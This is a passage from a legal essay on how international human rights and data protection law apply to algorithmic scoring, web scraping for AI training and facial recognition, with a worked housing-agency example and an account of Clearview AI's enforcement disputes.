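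Academic supporters of regulated use include Gikay (2026), whose *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* proposes general rules in legislation and detailed rules in instruments that ministers can update. The rules would cover tools that infer things about people as well as tools that identify them. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform organisation, would extend the law to any public body engaged in enforcement, including the benefits department, so a fraud score would face the same scrutiny as a police camera.

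Regulation's weak point is that permitted uses tend to multiply. According to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026), Home Office documents describe live facial recognition for administrative immigration enforcement. A campaigner for EU citizens' rights warned that errors in immigration records could cause officers to stop the wrong people, even if the software matched every face correctly.

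A state can ban some uses and regulate others, and the test suggests which uses belong in each group. A ban makes sense for a use that no plausible change in the facts would make lawful, such as choosing whom the police stop by reading emotions from people's faces. When lawfulness depends on the accuracy of the tool or the seriousness of the crime, prior approval by an independent body is better than a ban or a lawsuit years later.

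### The housing claimant, step by step

Suppose a statute lets the housing agency "process claimants' data to prevent fraud and support claimants". The agency investigates the woman because her fraud score is 0.71, and an official postpones her training course because her depression score is 0.64.

Storing or using either score interferes with her privacy, and under the German court's reasoning, computing it does too. If the agency deleted both scores without reading them, the interference would be slight.

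Neither score has an adequate basis in law, because the statute does not say whom the agency may score, which facts it may use or what may follow. The Welsh police lost in court over similar gaps. A British court might let published agency rules fill them, but under General Comment 16 the legislation itself should specify in detail the circumstances in which interference is permitted. The fraud score would meet the legal requirement if parliament listed the permitted data and required a named official to approve each investigation. The depression score would need a provision that expressly mentioned health.

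Preventing fraud and supporting people who are ill are both legitimate aims, but if the agency relies on the second, it would have to show that it computed the score for that purpose. An internal memo about saving money on training places would undermine that claim.

**Effectiveness.** Suppose investigators check, with equal care, 200 claimants who score above 0.7 and 200 chosen at random. If they find fraud in 140 of the first group and 10 of the second, the score helps them find fraud. If they find it in 12 and 10, the difference could easily be chance, and the agency has no good evidence that its score works. The agency would then fail OHCHR's test, whereas the Hague court might have let it keep using the score.

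The agency could use milder means, such as comparing claimants' declared income with tax records or asking for a missing payslip. If these found as many frauds, it would not need the fraud score. It could also ask the woman whether she wants help or more time. Her answer would be more reliable than the depression score and would leave her to decide what to disclose, so the depression score fails the milder-means test on almost any facts.

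**Balance.** Even in the good result, 60 of the 200 flagged claimants did nothing wrong. If a flag leads only to a letter asking for payslips, that may be acceptable. If the agency suspends rent payments while it investigates, some of the 60 could lose their homes, and the score should fail this test. The agency would also have to tell claimants about the scoring, explain the main factors and let someone independent test the model. An official would need to look at each file before acting, since the Committee rejected an automatic rule in G.T.V.B. The agency would have to justify or remove any factor, such as moving house, that counts mainly against disabled claimants.

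The fraud score could therefore be lawful under a better statute, with good evidence and mild consequences. The depression score could be lawful only in a very different setting. For example, a hospital might use a similar model to warn a nurse that a patient on the ward was at immediate risk of suicide. The aim would be to save a life, the danger would be identifiable, and a clinician would check the warning at once. A housing agency does not treat patients, so it could not justify the score that way.

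## Whether the duties reach companies and people abroad

Suppose the housing agency bought its depression model from a company in another country instead of building it. The company trained the model on millions of posts that its software had copied from public forums about health, including some that the claimant had written under her own name. Article 17 still governs what the agency does with the scores, but it is much less clear what the claimant can demand of the company, or of the government of the country where the company has its offices.

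### The state's duty to protect people from companies

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004) explains that the Covenant binds states and has no "direct horizontal effect", so a person cannot sue a company or another private party for breaching it. But states must "ensure" the rights as well as respect them. A state may therefore violate the Covenant if it lets a company harm people or does not exercise due diligence to prevent, investigate, punish or redress the harm. The Committee gave privacy as an example, because Article 17 itself requires protection by law.

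The Committee also rejects economic considerations as an excuse for failing to give effect to the rights. A government could not justify leaving scraping (the automated copying of web pages) unregulated on the grounds that it hoped to attract AI companies.

The duty is one of effort, however, so the claimant would have to show that her state did too little. A state with a sound data protection law and a working regulator might win even though the company harmed her. She would have a stronger case against a state with no such law.

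The UN Human Rights Committee applied this reasoning to the United States, which has no general federal privacy law, in its *Concluding observations on the fifth periodic report of the United States* (2023). It was concerned that agencies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used databases that private companies compiled without people's consent. It recommended data privacy legislation for both the public and private sectors, enforced by independent authorities. Without such laws, an agency could avoid the limits on its own conduct by buying data it could not lawfully collect.

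### The responsibility of companies

Companies have a separate responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles also cover access to a remedy and the state's duty to protect people. The responsibility to respect human rights applies to every company, even in countries whose governments neglect their own duties. It is an expected standard of conduct and does not create legal liability.

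Under the principles, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, as OHCHR expects states to, and report the results. How much a company must do depends on its part in the harm. A company that causes the harm should stop. One that contributes to it should end its contribution and use its influence over the others involved. One connected to the harm only through its business relationships, such as a supplier of computing power to the model's developer, should use whatever influence it has.

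The developer of the depression model caused at least the copying. Due diligence would have meant asking before training whether it needed health forums. It would also have meant removing names and testing whether the finished model disclosed facts about the people who wrote the posts. The developer should also have given those people a way to complain. Acting before training matters because a trained model is hard to correct, as in Holmen's case.

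In 2025, OHCHR reported to the Human Rights Council on how the Guiding Principles apply to AI companies. According to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the report recommended that states make due diligence compulsory and that companies set up effective grievance mechanisms. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the Covenant's sister treaty, suggests that governments could favour companies with robust due diligence when awarding public contracts. The housing agency, for example, could have refused to buy a model whose developer would not explain where the training data came from.

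The EU's 2024 directive on corporate due diligence will require companies to look for harms that include arbitrary interference with privacy, which the Covenant prohibits. It covers only very large companies and does not apply yet. An intergovernmental working group has been drafting a binding treaty on business and human rights since 2014, and was still reporting on its work on 11 March 2026, according to the United Nations' programme for the Human Rights Council's *26th Meeting* (2026).

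For now, the strictest rules on scraping are in data protection law. Under the GDPR, a developer needs a legal basis for using personal data. Developers cannot realistically obtain consent from millions of strangers, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests". To do so, they must have a lawful interest in using the data, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. In December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that AI training could pass this test, depending on the circumstances.

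In May 2025 an appeal court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. Meta had told its users about the plan and let them object. People usually get no notice when a stranger scrapes their posts, so their interests should weigh more heavily. The claimant also faces an exception to the GDPR's ban on using health data, which covers information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. That exception could apply to her own posts, though not to a post by her sister about her illness.

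### "Within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction"

Article 2(1) of the Covenant requires each state to respect and ensure the rights of all individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". If both conditions must hold, a state owes nothing under the Covenant to a person abroad whose messages it reads. The United States has interpreted the article this way since 1995, when Conrad Harper, the State Department's legal adviser, told the UN Human Rights Committee that the drafters had voted to add "within its territory" to limit the treaty's reach. The US government later relied on the plain text to defend this "long-standing position".

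Harold Koh, one of Harper's successors, disagreed. In the US State Department's *Memorandum Opinion on the Geographic Scope of the International Covenant* (2010), he concluded that the 1995 reading was "no longer tenable". It implied that the drafters intended the Covenant not to prohibit a state from torturing someone outside its borders, which Koh found hard to accept. He also found the text less plain than Harper had claimed. "And" might mean that both conditions must hold, or it might join two groups of people whom the treaty protects. The limit on territory might also apply only to the duty to "ensure" rights, not to the duty to "respect" them.

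Koh preferred to separate the duty to respect rights from the duty to ensure them. In his view, a state must respect the rights of anyone over whom it exercises "authority or effective control", wherever they are, because that only requires it to restrain its own agents. It must ensure rights, by passing laws against harm from others, only for people who are both in its territory and under its jurisdiction, because otherwise it would be legislating inside other countries.

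The drafting history fits this distinction fairly well. When Eleanor Roosevelt defended the words "within its territory" in 1950, the United States was concerned that the Covenant might oblige it to legislate for people in occupied Germany, Austria and Japan. That concern is a reason to limit the duty to ensure rights, but it has little to do with whether American officials may violate them.

The US government did not adopt Koh's conclusion. At the 2014 review in Geneva, its delegation repeated the older reading, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Reviews the Report of the United States* (2014). Committee members objected that the United States had made no reservation on the point when it ratified the treaty. One said that if every state read the Covenant this way, there would be no protection of rights. That is an exaggeration for most rights, since each state would still owe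 them to people at home, but it is closer to the truth for surveillance, because governments could spy freely on each other's residents and then exchange the results.

The Committee's test, set out in General Comment 31, is whether a person is within a state's "power or effective control". This fits detention and occupation more easily than data collection, since an agency that copies the email of someone in Kenya does not control that person. OHCHR's 2014 report proposed asking whether the state controls the communications infrastructure it taps. The European Court of Human Rights took another approach in 2023, when two men living in Germany and the United States complained about British interception. It held that the interference with their privacy took place in Britain, where the intelligence services searched and used the messages. That reasoning is harder to apply to Article 2(1) of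 the Covenant because the article refers to where the individual is.

For privacy, the UN Human Rights Committee has largely moved past the question of control. It told the United States in 2023 that surveillance must be lawful, necessary and proportionate "regardless of the nationality or location" of the people under surveillance. The three positions have different consequences for spying and for scraping:

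| Whose reading | An intelligence agency intercepts the email of a person abroad | A company copies the posts of a person abroad |
|---|---|---|
| US government | The Covenant does not apply | The Covenant does not apply |
| Koh's memorandum | The state must respect privacy if it controls "the person or context" | The company's home state need not regulate it for that person's benefit |
| UN Human Rights Committee | The interception must be lawful, necessary and proportionate | Unsettled |

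Even Koh's reading would therefore not help the housing claimant against the company's home state. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights expects states to regulate companies domiciled in their territory partly for the benefit of people abroad. But the treaty it monitors has no clause confining a state's duties to its territory, and it covers matters such as health and housing but has no article on privacy.

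### Data that nobody exported

Data protection laws have long regulated transfers of personal data abroad. If a hospital in Chile sends patients' records to a company in Canada, the Chilean regulator can order the hospital to stop. But if the Canadian company copies what Chilean patients have posted online, no organisation in Chile has sent the data, so the regulator has no one local to give orders to.

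Brian Nougrères, the Special Rapporteur on privacy, devoted her March 2026 report to the Human Rights Council to this distinction. According to CADE, she urged states to consider negotiating a treaty on personal data that covers direct collection from abroad. She also recommended that each country extend its own data protection law to foreign organisations that collect data about its residents.

The report builds on a proposal to update the UN's non-binding 1990 guidelines on computerised personal data files. Brian Nougrères (2024), in *Right to privacy*, found that the old guidelines contain no right to object to processing, no right to compensation and no protection against automated decisions. Her draft adds all three and covers both public and private organisations. It would also require states to protect people from data collectors with no office in their country.

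Some of the new principles would help the housing claimant a lot. She could demand an explanation specific to her case from whoever made a decision about her, and there would have to be an accountable person she could raise concerns with. Another principle would bar organisations from recording health data likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, with narrow exceptions.

The draft's principle on automated decisions gives limited protection. It does not apply where domestic law authorises the processing, and the draft grants a right to human intervention only to people who have a contract or have consented. The claimant has no contract and has not consented, because the agency acts under a statute. The draft is also somewhat inconsistent, since one principle forbids recording certain sensitive data and another prescribes how to keep such data secure. A government could reconcile them by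 reading the second as covering data recorded under an exception, but a treaty would need to be clearer.

Governments agreed more on the problem than on the remedy. MacPhail's *The Global Privacy Gap* (2026) reports that China and Ecuador called for a new binding instrument. The Kingdom of the Netherlands' delegate, in its *Interactive Dialogue* statement, described foreign collectors as "virtually present in our lives, but legally absent from our jurisdictions" and asked how best to develop a treaty or update a standard. The European Union, in its *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy* (2026), called for global standards without endorsing a treaty. The Nordic-Baltic States, in their *Interactive Dialogue with the SR on the right to privacy* (2026), recommended an existing treaty, the Council of Europe's data protection convention, which any state may ask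 to join.

India (2026) insisted that any international framework respect each state's sovereign right to regulate data and not put developing countries at a disadvantage. The African Group pointed out that Article 17 already protects privacy, while Malawi and others said they needed money and training before they could run effective data protection systems. The United States was not on the list of speakers.

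Some scholars doubt that a new treaty is necessary. Seibert-Fohr (2021), in *Unpacking the International Right to Privacy*, argues that international law already covers digital surveillance, because the UN Human Rights Committee has worked out what Article 17 requires while reviewing states' reports. This argument is persuasive for surveillance by governments but less so for surveillance by a foreign company, since the Committee has not settled which state must restrain the company.

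Negotiating a treaty could also weaken the protection people already have. UCI Law's *Advancing Digital Rights through UN Treaty Body Litigation* (2022) notes that resistance from authoritarian-minded governments has sometimes kept UN bodies from stating digital rights in the strongest terms. China, which wants a binding instrument, signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so Article 17 does not bind it. If China joined a new treaty, people might gain their first claim like Article 17's against it, but China might also use the negotiations to strengthen governments' control over data.

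MacPhail suggests a different argument, based on the right of peoples to self-determination in Article 1 of the Covenant. On this view, foreign platforms that predict and steer a population's behaviour interfere with its collective autonomy. Anyone making this argument would have to show that the platforms steer the population, which is much harder than showing that they collected its data. The Committee would also decline to hear a people's claim under Article 1, as it did with the Lubicon Lake Band.

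### The European conventions and national laws

The Council of Europe's Convention 108, which opened for signature in 1981, remains the main binding treaty on personal data. It requires each party to write its principles into national law for the public and private sectors. Personal data must be accurate and relevant to their purpose, and people must be able to see and correct data about themselves. By 2025 the convention had 55 parties, including Argentina, Mexico, Senegal and Uruguay, but not the United States, China or India.

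The convention has no court of its own, although the European Court of Human Rights often refers to it. The 1981 text has no rule on automated decisions. A 2018 protocol would give people the right to have their views considered before such a decision and to learn the reasoning behind the processing. The protocol needs 38 ratifications to take effect and had just over 30 in 2025.

The Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and had none when Switzerland signed in March 2025. A signature alone does not oblige a state to carry out the treaty.

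The convention's treatment of companies was the most contested part of the negotiations. Its principles, which include privacy, apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. A state could therefore join without imposing the convention's rules on a developer that scrapes health forums for its own commercial use. The convention also exempts activities that protect national security. If the housing agency's country ratified the convention, the claimant would have a better argument against the agency than against the company that sold the agency the model.

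National laws reach further, but they differ in which foreign companies they cover. The GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. India told the Council that its 2023 data protection act addressed the gap, but the act applies abroad only when the processing relates to offering goods or services in India. It doesn't cover a foreign company that profiles people in India without offering them goods or services. The act also excludes personal data that people have made public themselves, so it would leave much scraping unregulated even when the company is in India.

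### What happens after a ruling

Under General Comment 31, a remedy should include compensation where appropriate, an end to the violation, and changes to laws or practices that would otherwise cause it again. But in 2010 the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, calculated that governments had satisfactorily implemented only about one in eight of the UN Human Rights Committee's Views that found a violation. That count is old and excludes partial compliance, such as the Dutch response to N.K.

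Where states have complied, domestic politics has usually helped. After *Toonen*, Australia's parliament passed a law in 1994 protecting consenting adults' sexual conduct in private, but Tasmania did not repeal its provisions until 1997, when activists had a case before the country's highest court. In 2018, the year after the Committee's Views, New South Wales dropped the requirement that G. had challenged. But Australia had legalised same-sex marriage by then, which removed the reason for the requirement.

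National courts can strongly affect whether states act on the findings of UN committees. In 2006 Sri Lanka's Supreme Court refused to reopen the conviction of Nallaratnam Singarasa, although the Committee had found that his trial violated the Covenant. The judges held that the president had acted unconstitutionally in accepting the complaints procedure. In 2018, however, Spain's Supreme Court enforced a decision of the UN committee on discrimination against women. It ordered the state to compensate a mother whose former husband had killed their daughter during a visit that the authorities had allowed.

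Most of the largest AI developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, and individuals cannot bring complaints against either country to the Human Rights Committee. China is not a party to the Covenant, and the United States has not accepted the individual complaints procedure. People elsewhere have to rely mainly on their own regulators.

Clearview AI shows how hard it can be to apply these duties to a company abroad. The American company copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and social media and sold police forces a service that finds matches for a picture. In May 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner fined it about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in the UK. Clearview appealed, and a tribunal cancelled the fine in October 2023. By then the company no longer had British customers and served only foreign law enforcement and national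 security bodies. The tribunal accepted that the service was connected with monitoring people's behaviour in Britain, but held that data protection law did not cover what foreign governments did.

The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that having foreign states as customers does not exempt a private company from the law, and it sent the rest of Clearview's appeal back to the lower tribunal. The regulator had established its authority, but more than three years after the fine it still had not shown that Clearview must pay.

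Regulators in other countries have had similar trouble collecting. France fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not shown it had complied. When the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024, Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. The regulator began considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

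Americans obtained more through an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting someone's biometric data and allows people to sue. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under that law by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses across the United States. A court approved a second settlement in 2025 that gave the people in the database a claim to a share of the company's value. American courts could enforce the Illinois law because Clearview had offices and money in the United States, an advantage that no European regulator had.
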